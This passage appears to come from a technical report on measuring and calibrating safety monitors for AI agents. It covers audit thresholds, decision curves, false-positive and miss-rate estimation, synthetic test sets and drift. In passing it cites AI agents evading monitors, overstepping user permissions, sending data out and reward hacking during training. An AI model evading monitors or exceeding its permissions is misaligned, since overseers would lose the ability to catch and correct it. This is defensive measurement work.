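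Suppose each of these two streams has 50,000 runs and monitor C scores them all. If staff audit the 1,000 runs with the highest scores overall, they find about 15 harmful runs. If they rank runs by probability of harm instead, nearly all the audits go to the riskier stream and they find about 20. The order of runs within each stream stays the same. Adding a constant to the log-odds in each stream, as in the base-rate correction, is enough to make scores comparable across the two streams.

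The same problem arises in medicine when one hospital uses another's model. *Calibration: the Achilles heel of predictive analytics* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) points out that a model developed where a disease is common, such as a university hospital, may systematically overestimate risk where it is rarer, such as a regional hospital. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) compares calibrated scores to temperatures in degrees, which let everyone use the same definition of a fever. A company could also learn a separate threshold for each stream from past outcomes, without using probabilities, but it would have to relearn the thresholds whenever costs or base rates changed.

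### Combining monitors and counting what got through

The company also needs a common scale to combine scores from two monitors that use different ones. If both flag a run, each with a likelihood ratio of 92 like monitor B, and their errors are independent, the probability of harm rises from 0.02% to about 63%. If the second monitor only repeats the first, the probability is 1.8%, the same as after one flag. Calibrating each monitor separately doesn't show whether their errors are independent, so the company has to fit the combination on runs that both have scored.

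Kudum and colleagues combined the log-odds of a code reviewer and a separate monitor using logistic regression. For three of the four reviewers, the monitor alone had a better Brier score than the combination. For the fourth, the strongest, the combination improved the score only from 0.2216 to 0.2199, which could be due to chance. In another test, they gave the reviewers a warning or an all-clear with a stated reliability. In 11 of 12 comparisons, multiplying the odds in code gave better probabilities than asking the reviewer to revise its own.

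A company can also use the probabilities to estimate how much harm it is accepting in the runs that nobody audits. The expected number of harmful runs among them is the sum of their probabilities of harm, which for recalibrated B is 99,000 × 0.002%, or about 2. At $1 million each, the expected loss is about $2 million. A company deciding whether to keep an agent in service would want this estimate, and can't get it from a ranked list. The estimate only requires the probabilities to be right on average across the unaudited runs.

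### Net benefit and decision curves

Doctors also have to weigh wasted effort against missed cases, and they developed a measure for it. In *Decision curve analysis* (Vickers and Elkin, 2006), the starting point is the probability of disease at which a patient would choose treatment. This threshold shows how the patient weighs the two errors. Someone who would have a biopsy at a 20% risk of cancer, but not below it, treats an unnecessary biopsy as a quarter as bad as a missed cancer, because 20% is odds of 1 to 4. With p_t for the threshold and n for the number of cases,

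net benefit = true positives / n − (false positives / n) × p_t / (1 − p_t).

A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold and compares the model with treating everyone and treating no one. According to *Decision curve analysis revisited*, the threshold is the loss from treating a healthy person, divided by the sum of that loss and the profit from treating a sick one. The audit rule fits this framework because auditing a harmless run loses c and auditing a harmful one gains aL − c on average, which again gives a threshold of c / (aL).

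At a threshold of 0.01%, each false positive has a weight of about 0.0001. Monitor B's net benefit per 100,000 runs is 18 − 982 × 0.0001, or 17.9 harmful runs. Monitor A gives every run a probability of 0.02%, which is above the threshold, so its users audit everything, and its net benefit is 20 − 99,980 × 0.0001, or 10.0. Finding a harmful run is worth about $500,000, so the net benefit is about $8.95 million for B and $5 million for A.

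The table gives five points on each decision curve. B's raw verdicts count as probabilities of 1 and 0, following *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, so B's users audit the same 1,000 runs at every threshold.

| Threshold | Monitor A | B, raw verdicts | B, recalibrated |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.001% | 19.0 | 18.0 | 19.0 |
| 0.01% | 10.0 | 17.9 | 17.9 |
| 0.1% | 0 | 17.0 | 17.0 |
| 1% | 0 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
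| 2% | 0 | −2.0 | 0 |

A always does exactly as well as the better of the two defaults, auditing everything or auditing nothing. Recalibration helps B only at the two ends of the table, where it shows that the passed runs are worth auditing too or that even the flagged runs aren't.

Van Calster and Vickers (2015), in *Calibration of risk prediction models*, simulated models with AUCs from 0.57 to 0.998 and deliberately distorted their probabilities. Distortion always reduced net benefit, but less for models that discriminated well. Distorted models sometimes did worse than both defaults when they understated risk at a threshold below the base rate, or overstated it at a threshold above. Models whose only distortion was probabilities too close to the base rate never did worse than both defaults. Monitor C fits the pattern for understated risk. The 0.01% threshold is below the 0.02% base rate,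 and when C's probabilities are ten times too low, the company gains less ($4.9 million) than by auditing every run ($5.0 million).

Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues illustrate the harm of poor calibration in medicine by comparing two models of the ten-year risk of heart disease, tested on 2 million British patients. QRISK2 had an AUC of 0.771 and was well calibrated. NICE Framingham had a slightly higher AUC, 0.776, but overstated the risk. At the traditional treatment threshold of 20%, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and NICE Framingham would select 206. Many of the extra men would get treatment that their true risk didn't justify.

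This example depends on the fixed threshold. If there were places for exactly 110 men per 1,000, only the ranking would matter, and the two models would probably do about equally well. Doctors usually decide on each patient separately, whereas auditors share a budget, so the medical argument applies to monitoring mainly where a company can buy more audits or leave some unused.

### Losses that nobody can estimate

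These calculations need a figure for L, and a fixed audit budget already implies one, even if nobody can put a price on an agent that helps to build a weapon or destroys a hospital's records. Van Calster and Vickers make a similar point about medicine, where choosing a risk threshold conveys a view of the relative costs. With monitor C and 1,000 audits, the last run audited has about a 0.26% probability of being harmful. If the company could buy further audits at $50 and chooses not to, it is acting as if a harmful run costs no more than about $38,000.

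A company may stop at 1,000 audits because it can't find more people with the right expertise. Another audit would then cost far more than $50, so the implied price would be higher. The implied price can also span a wide range. With B, stopping after the 1,000 flagged runs is the right choice for any loss between about $5,600 and $5 million, so a company can be wrong about the loss by a factor of hundreds and still make the same decision. The reply shows that a company can't avoid setting a price, but it doesn't help the company find the right one.

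The objection is stronger for true catastrophes, because their probability is as uncertain as their cost. If a run has somewhere between a one-in-a-billion and a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $100 billion loss, an audit with a 50% chance of averting that loss is worth between $50 and $50,000. A record of 100,000 runs could not narrow that range. It seems more sensible to set aside some audits for runs in which an agent could have caused such a loss, and to rank those runs by suspicion. The number of audits set aside still implies a price, but choosing it doesn't require assuming that the monitor can distinguish a one-in-a-million chance from a one-in-a-billion chance.

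### Calibration near the threshold

For a yes-or-no audit decision, a probability needs to be accurate only near the threshold. At a 0.01% threshold, a run with a 5% probability of harm gets an audit whether the monitor outputs 5% or 60%. Van Calster and Vickers cite a general result from Baker and colleagues that if true risk rises with estimated risk, decisions at a threshold are best when the estimate at that threshold is correct. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) likewise relates the decision loss from miscalibration to the calibration error within particular score ranges.

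A version of a monitor with lower average calibration error can therefore lead to worse audit decisions. The version of B that gives its flagged runs 60% and the rest 0% has an expected calibration error of 0.0058, but it leads to the right audits at a threshold of 0.01%. Another version might give the flagged runs the correct 1.8% and the rest 0.02% instead of the correct 0.002%. Its error would be only 0.0002, about a thirtieth as large, but it would lead the company to waste $3.95 million auditing the passed runs. Ranking runs by probability × severity is more demanding, because a minor harm may reach the cut-off at 5% and a severe one at 0.001%. The probabilities therefore have to be in the right proportion to one another over that whole range.

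A company that knows its monitor is miscalibrated, but not in which direction, can adjust the threshold. *Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (2022) examines which threshold is best when only a limit on the calibration error is known. In the example with monitor C, miscalibrated probabilities cost the company $2.6 million compared with correct ones if they are ten times too low, and $1.4 million if they are ten times too high. If both errors are equally likely, halving the threshold to 0.005% raises the average net gain from about $5.5 million to $5.9 million.

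Checking the probabilities near the threshold is expensive. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues mention a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the disease and 200 without for a precise calibration curve. Among runs with a true probability of 0.01%, finding even 20 harmful ones would take about 200,000 audits and cost $10 million. A company will therefore probably test its probabilities most thoroughly on the most suspicious runs, which it would audit anyway, and least thoroughly on runs at the threshold.

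## How well detection can be measured before deployment

The running example treats monitor B's error rates as known, but a real company has to estimate them from labelled runs. Harmless runs are easy to collect, but measuring a very low false-positive rate takes very many of them. Harmful runs are scarce, and many of those in test sets are invented.

### Too few harmless runs

Suppose a company wants a false-positive rate of 0.1% and has 1,000 harmless runs to test on. It sets the threshold at the highest score among them, so the monitor flags exactly one. The threshold then depends on a single score, so the range for the true false-positive rate is wide, from 0.003% to 0.37% with 95% probability. For the same target, 100,000 harmless runs would narrow the range to between 0.08% and 0.12%.

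A test without any false alarms doesn't show that the rate is zero. If the true rate is f, the chance of no false alarm in n independent harmless runs is (1 − f)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving gives

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3. Zero false alarms in 1,000 runs therefore means, with 95% confidence, a rate below 0.3%. The company needs 3,000 clean runs to claim a rate below 0.1%, and 30,000 to claim one below 0.01%.

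*BioFirewall* (2026) tests language models as screeners for biological hazards. Three of its models raised no false alarms on 63, 82 and 100 harmless items, and the paper gives all three a 95% interval of 0 to 0 for the false-positive rate. It used the bootstrap, which resamples the observed results and so cannot produce a false alarm when none was observed. The exact one-sided 95% upper limits are 4.6%, 3.6% and 3.0%. The paper also leaves out of its rates any items on which a model refused or failed to answer. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a verdict on 82 harmless items but only 29 hazardous ones. If each refusal led to an audit, its detection rate and probably its false-positive rate would be higher than reported.

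The rule also assumes that the runs are independent. *Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes* (2026), a test of security software for agents, reports zero false alarms in 10,000 samples and gives an upper limit of 0.0384% on the false-alarm rate, slightly above 3/n because it comes from a two-sided interval. But the samples came from templates. If there were 100 templates, and all samples from the same template got the same verdict, the test would provide only as much evidence as 100 independent runs, and the limit would be about 3%.

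### Fitting a curve to the tail

An analyst with too few harmless runs can extrapolate. Balkema and de Haan in 1974, and Pickands in 1975, showed that for a wide class of distributions, the part above a high enough level u has approximately the same family of shapes:

P(S > u + x | S > u) ≈ (1 + ξx/β)^(−1/ξ)

β sets the scale of the tail, and ξ determines how heavy it is. When ξ is 0, the expression becomes e^(−x/β), so the tail falls off exponentially. The analyst picks u, fits β and ξ to the scores above u, and uses the fitted tail to estimate the threshold for a rate too low to observe directly.

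Suppose a monitor's raw score has no upper limit, and 50 of 1,000 harmless runs score above 2, by 0.5 on average. With an exponential tail (shape parameter ξ = 0), the false-positive rate at a threshold t is 0.05 × e^(−(t − 2)/0.5), which reaches 0.1% at 3.96 and 0.01% at 5.11. If the tail is actually a little heavier, with ξ = 0.2 and the same average, the rate at 3.96 is 0.17%, which is tolerable, but the rate at 5.11 is 0.046%, almost five times the target. Fifty scores are too few to tell which tail is right, because the standard error of ξ is about 0.14.

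The method assumes that runs far out in the tail are the same kind as those just above u, which may well be false for agents. Suppose 1 harmless run in 2,000 is an authorised security test, which looks exactly like an attack and scores 9. A sample of 1,000 runs has a 61% chance of containing none. In that case, the fitted curve would estimate a false-positive rate of 0.01% at a threshold of 5.11, but the security tests would add another 0.05%. Coarse scores are also a problem, because if many runs tie at 10 out of 10, there is no tail above them to fit.

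A fitted curve can reasonably extrapolate a few times beyond the data, but it is a poor substitute for 30,000 harmless runs, which a company with live traffic can usually collect.

### Harmful runs in the harmless set

Live traffic isn't all harmless, though. If a share ρ of the supposedly harmless runs are in fact harmful, the monitor's measured false-positive rate is

(1 − ρ)f + ρd,

where d is its detection rate. Each harmful run that the monitor correctly flags counts against it.

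Suppose 2% of a company's supposedly harmless runs are harmful, about the rate at which Transluce's judge found severe monitor evasion in public coding sessions. A monitor with a true false-positive rate of 0.1% and a detection rate of 90% would then have a measured false-positive rate of 1.9%, nineteen times the true rate. If the company raised the threshold until the measured rate fell to 0.1%, the monitor could catch at most 5% of the harmful runs, because catching more would by itself exceed the limit. If only 0.02% of the runs were harmful, the error would be much smaller, but catching 90% of them would still add 0.018 percentage points to the measured rate, more than a 0.01% limit allows.

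The remedy takes fairly little work, because only the flagged runs need rechecking. In Anthropic's test, the Claude Code classifier blocked about 40 of 10,000 real tool calls, a false-positive rate of 0.4%. Sampling error alone leaves a range of about 0.29% to 0.54% for that rate. Anthropic doesn't say whether anyone checked the 40 blocked calls. If 10 of the blocks were right, the rate would be 0.3%.

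The company shouldn't add the harmful runs it finds this way to the same monitor's detection test. The monitor flagged all of them, so including them would inflate its measured detection rate.

### Fifty-two real cases

The classifier's miss rate is much less certain than its false alarm rate. Anthropic reports that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped. If that means 9 of 52, the 95% interval is roughly 9% to 30%. Narrowing the interval to about 5 points on either side would take some 220 cases, and 2 points would take about 1,400.

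The first stage's 6.6% miss rate doesn't match a whole number of misses out of 52 cases, since three would be 5.8% and four would be 7.7%. The figures may be averages over several passes through the same cases. Repeated passes even out the classifier's randomness, but they don't add new cases, so the interval would hardly shrink.

The way Anthropic collected the cases could make the classifier look better than it is. Someone had to refuse or flag each action, so actions that nobody noticed are missing, and people and classifiers tend to notice the same things. In the study with paid testers, the classifier allowed 11.0% of all the dangerous commands but only 4.2% of those the testers stopped, so a test set of the stopped commands would have understated the miss rate by more than half. The overeager actions are different, so this ratio may not apply to them, but the bias probably runs in the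 same direction.

Anthropic also used these 52 cases to tune the first stage and to compare other designs, such as showing the classifier the agent's own messages. Choosing a design by its score on a small test set makes that design look better than it is. If five designs were equally good and their errors were independent, the measured miss rate of the best-scoring design would be about 6 percentage points below its true rate. The effect is smaller when designs are tested on the same cases, because they make many of the same errors. Its size here could be measured only by testing on new cases.

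### What synthetic cases can stand for

The full classifier missed 5.7% of Anthropic's 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out, such as uploads of sensitive files or credentials hidden in a web address. That is a third of its miss rate on the real cases. The interval for the synthetic cases (4.4% to 7.3%) doesn't overlap with the one for the real cases, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

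The synthetic and real sets differ in the kind of harm as well as in where the cases came from, so the results don't show that synthetic cases are three times too easy. Most of the real misses that Anthropic examined were mistakes about the user's consent. That mistake hardly arises when an agent posts passwords to an unknown server, because the agent rarely has anything that resembles consent. The synthetic set tests whether the classifier recognises dangerous commands, including disguised ones, but gives little information about cases where the command is plain and the permission is unclear.

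Test makers can also construct that kind of ambiguity. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) takes 40 scenarios and gives each four different authorisations, so a guardrail has to judge the permission instead of reacting to the operation. This produces 160 inputs, but the paper warns that they aren't 160 independent scenarios.

The same caution applies to any generated set. If every idea appears in k versions, and the results of two versions of the same idea have a correlation of r, then n cases carry about as much information as n / (1 + (k − 1)r) independent ones. If Anthropic's 1,000 attempts were 50 ideas in 20 versions each, with a correlation of 0.5 (the grouping and the correlation are both guesses), they would be equivalent to about 95 independent cases, and the interval around 5.7% would run from 2.5% to 12%.

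Synthetic cases are most useful for comparing two versions of a monitor on a kind of harm that people already understand, and for noticing when an update makes a monitor worse. If the few real cases a company has get similar scores to synthetic cases of the same kind, the company can reasonably use synthetic cases to make up for the shortage of real ones. Synthetic cases can't show which kinds of harm will occur, or how often, because the people who wrote them chose which kinds to include and how many of each.

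### Why calibration is harder to verify

A company that relies on a monitor's probabilities also has to test their calibration. *The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026) argues that this becomes harder as errors become rarer. The paper considers a model that answers questions and states its confidence. Let ε be the model's error rate and m the number of answers that someone has marked right or wrong. At each confidence level p, the gap Δ(p) is the model's accuracy minus p, and the calibration error is the average size of the gap. Wang assumes that the gap changes smoothly, so that if two confidence levels differ by 0.1, their gaps differ by at most 0.1 × L, for some constant L.

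Estimating the calibration error with B equal bins introduces two errors. Within a bin of width 1/B, the gap can vary by up to L/B, and averaging can hide that much. Narrower bins hide less but contain fewer answers. With about m/B answers per bin, and a variance of about ε for each outcome, the noise in a bin's gap is about √(εB/m). This noise doesn't average out across bins, because the calibration error counts gaps in both directions as positive. The total,

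L/B + √(εB/m),

is lowest when B is about (L²m/ε)^(1/3), and it is then of the order of

(Lε/m)^(1/3).

Halving the error therefore takes eight times as many labels, compared with four times for an ordinary average.

Wang also proves a limit on accuracy that applies to every method, not just binning. The proof constructs two families of gap curves with many small bumps. The families have different calibration errors, but m labels aren't enough to tell them apart reliably, so any estimator must be wrong about one of them. The minimax rate, which is the worst-case error of the best method, is therefore (Lε/m)^(1/3), up to a logarithmic factor that the proof leaves open.

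#### The figures for MMLU

MMLU is a multiple-choice exam with 14,042 questions. Llama 3.1 405B got 16% of the questions wrong, and Wang estimates L at 1.41. The formula then gives a floor of 0.025, below which differences in calibration error are indistinguishable from noise. (The paper's text gives 0.028, but one of its tables agrees with the formula.) The model's calibration error was 0.118, so MMLU is easily large enough to detect that it is miscalibrated, but not to distinguish it from a rival with an error of 0.110. The paper puts the floor for accuracy at 0.006.

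These floors are rough because the theory leaves a constant factor undetermined and the 95% interval for L runs from 1.13 to 3.02. Wang's claim that 77% of comparisons between three models on individual MMLU subjects are noise also seems mistaken, because it compares accuracy gaps with the floor for calibration. In professional law, which has 1,534 questions, the largest accuracy gap was 4 points. This is well below the calibration floor of 17.5 points, but above the accuracy floor of about 2 points given by the paper's own formula.

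#### Rare errors

The floor falls as errors become rarer. At an error rate of 1%, it would be about 0.010 on MMLU instead of 0.025. But 0.010 is as large as the error rate itself, so the estimate would be nearly useless. Estimating the calibration error to within a fixed fraction of the error rate ε requires a number of labels proportional to L/ε², so halving the error rate quadruples the number of labels needed.

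A more basic limit applies near mε = 1. With fewer than 1/ε labels, the analyst expects less than one error in the sample and can't tell an error rate of ε from one twice as high. The same limit applies to evaluating a monitor, with the base rate of harmful runs in place of ε. At a base rate of 0.02%, the company would have to label 5,000 random runs to expect one harmful run.

Wang's 1/ε² result probably overstates how much harder calibration becomes to verify as harm gets rarer. The proof assumes that the scores are spread over a range of fixed width around 1 − ε. A calibrated model with an error rate of 0.02% has an average confidence of 99.98%, so most of its scores must lie in a far narrower range. If that range is about as wide as ε, the same trade-off between wide and narrow bins gives a floor of (Lε²/m)^(1/3), and the number of labels needed still grows, but only in proportion to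 1/ε. For 100,000 labelled runs, a base rate of 0.02% and L = 1, the floor is then about 0.007%, a third of the base rate, instead of 0.13%.

#### Choosing what to label

An auditor who chooses the inputs can estimate calibration error much more accurately. Wang's procedure uses half the labels to find where the model is overconfident and where it is underconfident. Once the auditor knows the direction of each gap, random errors in the two directions cancel, and the other half of the labels can measure the average gap. The estimation error falls to the order of √(ε/m), where ε is the model's error rate and m is the number of labels, and no longer depends on L. With L = 2.5, an error rate of 16% and 10,000 labels, it falls from 0.034 to 0.004, a gain of about 8.5 times, although the paper reports about 5. On MMLU, 2,000 chosen questions were enough to estimate the calibration error of three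 models to within about 0.009.

A company can choose which runs to label in the same way, because it has every run's score before labeling begins. It would mostly choose runs with scores near the audit threshold, where errors have serious consequences.

Wang also proves that without true labels, no method can guarantee an error below 0.5 when L is at least 1, because a calibrated model and a badly miscalibrated one can produce identical outputs. The paper applies this result to language models that judge other models. In the worst case, however, the judge's verdicts carry no information about the right answers. An AI reviewer that usually recognises harm provides imperfect labels, and auditors can measure how often they are wrong by checking a sample.

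One limitation Wang lists is the focus on expected calibration error, which is a poor guide to how useful a monitor is for audits. Another is the assumption of smoothness, that runs with similar scores are harmful at similar rates. This fails if, for instance, a monitor gives 90% to one kind of run that is nearly always harmful and 89% to another that almost never is.

### Misses that nobody sees

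Deployment produces new labels, but staff who audit only flagged runs learn about the monitor's precision and nothing about its misses. In *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), a language model labelled job postings as remote or not, and its "remote" labels were almost always correct. A researcher who read only those postings would not have learned that, in groups of jobs where remote work was likely, up to 26% of the postings the model hadn't labelled remote were remote too.

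Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, prove that labels from flagged items alone can't give a useful upper bound on misses. The remaining items could contain no harm or a great deal of it, so someone also has to audit a sample of the items the monitor passed. They also prove that ruling out m misses among N₀ passed items takes on the order of N₀/m labels, even if the auditor labels every flagged item and chooses each new item based on earlier results. When there are no misses to find, a plain random sample works about as well as any other method.

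For monitor B, which flags 18 harmful runs and passes 99,000 runs, the table shows how many random audits of passed runs would have to turn up nothing to establish a given detection rate with 95% confidence:

| Detection rate of at least | Misses to allow | Clean audits needed |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 162 | 1,800 |
| 50% | 18 | 14,400 |
| 90% | 2 | 62,500 |

Because B misses 2 runs, a sample of 62,500 would probably contain at least one of them, and the company would then need even more audits. A low limit on the rate of harm among passed runs can also leave room for a monitor to miss a large share of the harm. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari give the example of a corpus in which 1% of items are relevant and an audit shows that missed items make up at most 0.5% of the whole. This guarantees only that at least half of the relevant items were found. For a large stream of runs, the 3/n rule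 implies that bounding the rate of missed harm at 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 random audits that find no misses, which would cost $15 million at $50 each.

#### Weighting the audits

When runs have different chances of being audited, an analyst can correct for this with inverse-probability weighting. Each audited run counts as 1/q runs, where q was its probability of being audited. A flagged run that staff were certain to audit counts once, and a passed run with a 1% chance of an audit counts a hundred times. The estimated miss rate is the weighted number of harmful runs among audited passes, divided by the weighted number of harmful runs among all audited runs.

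Gao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *PinSieve*, describe such a system at Pinterest. A model scores images whose quality is in doubt, passes those below a threshold and sends the rest to reviewers. Staff also audit some of the passed images, and the system records each one's chance of an audit so that the results can be weighted. By this measure, the model passed about 42% of the images and missed about 13% of the low-quality ones. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) weights physicians' checks of clinical AI systems in the same way.

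The estimates are right on average, but when harm is rare, individual estimates can be far off. Suppose B's staff audit 1% of the passed runs at random. About 98% of the time they find neither of the 2 misses, and the estimated detection rate is 100%. Almost all the rest of the time they find one, which counts as 100 because they audit only 1 in 100 runs, and the estimate drops to 18 / 118, or 15%. The true rate is 90%, and the company will almost never get an estimate close to it.

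*Needle in a Haystack* (2020) recommends labelling informative cases more often when one class is very rare, and adjusting the sampling as labels come in. B gives only verdicts. If it gave a finer score, the staff could audit 10% of the 9,000 passed runs nearest the threshold and 0.1% of the other 90,000, for the same 990 audits. This helps if the misses score just below the threshold. A miss found among the other 90,000 counts as 1,000 misses, because only one in 1,000 of those runs is audited. Gao and colleagues cap extreme weights, which makes the estimate less variable but too low when the monitor gives misses very low scores. Weighting also cannot account for misses in runs that have no chance of being audited.

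### When behaviour changes

Companies can keep checking the false-positive rate on live traffic, because nearly every live run is harmless. They can start before the monitor's flags have any effect. Pinterest, for example, ran its new model alongside the old one for three weeks before letting it decide anything. If an update to the agent triples the number of flags, auditors will soon find out whether the extra ones are false.

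The detection rate, by contrast, holds only for the kinds of harm in the test and for agents that behave like those in it. Kezendirane's Gemini monitor, for example, flagged none of the runs that used an unfamiliar trick. Training a system against a monitor can also change the system's behaviour. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) found that a monitor's accuracy before such training was a poor guide to how well it worked during training. The interval of 9% to 30% for Claude Code's classifier accounts for sampling error in the 52 test cases, but not for changes in the kind of harm or the agent's behaviour.

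A company can still use a fixed set of harmful runs to check whether a new monitor is worse than the old one. If the agent changes, the company needs harmful runs from the new agent. Wang estimates how long a calibration check stays valid by dividing the tolerated error by the rate of drift. If a company can tolerate an error of 0.02 and calibration drifts by 0.005 a month, the check stays valid for four months. But measuring the drift requires new labels.

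### The average or the worst kind of harm

A single detection rate also averages over very different kinds of harm, so it depends on how many cases of each kind the test maker includes. Suppose a test has 500 file deletions, 450 data leaks and 50 cases of sabotaged code, and a monitor catches 95%, 94% and 20% of them, respectively. Its overall detection rate is 91%. If the three kinds were equally common, the same monitor's rate would be 70%.

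*A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026) shows how little an average can guarantee for a rare group. If a medical system is right for at least a share 1 − α of all patients, and a share π of patients have the disease, all its errors could still fall on the sick. The guarantee for sick patients is therefore only 1 − α/π, or zero if that is negative. With α at 10% and π at 22.8%, it is 56%. The same arithmetic applies to a rare kind of harm within a set of harmful runs. If sabotage makes up 5% of the set, a monitor could catch 91% of all the runs and still miss every case of sabotage.

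For planning audits, the average detection rate across kinds of harm is still the right figure, provided the company weights each kind by how often it is expected and how much damage it does. The lowest rate matters more when someone can choose the kind of harm. A user who wants to misuse an agent and learns that the monitor catches only 20% of sabotage has no reason to try anything else. The lowest rate also matters more for kinds of harm so severe that one miss would outweigh everything the monitor catches.

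But when many kinds of harm are each tested on only a few cases, the lowest detection rate is partly due to bad luck. If a monitor catches 90% of every kind of harm and is tested on 10 cases of each of 20 kinds, there is about a 77% chance that at least one kind will show a detection rate of 70% or lower. Dividing harm into finer kinds will make the lowest rate look even worse. The company can guard against this by fixing the kinds in advance, giving the number of cases beside every rate, and retesting the kind with the lowest rate on new cases before deciding that the monitor has a blind spot.
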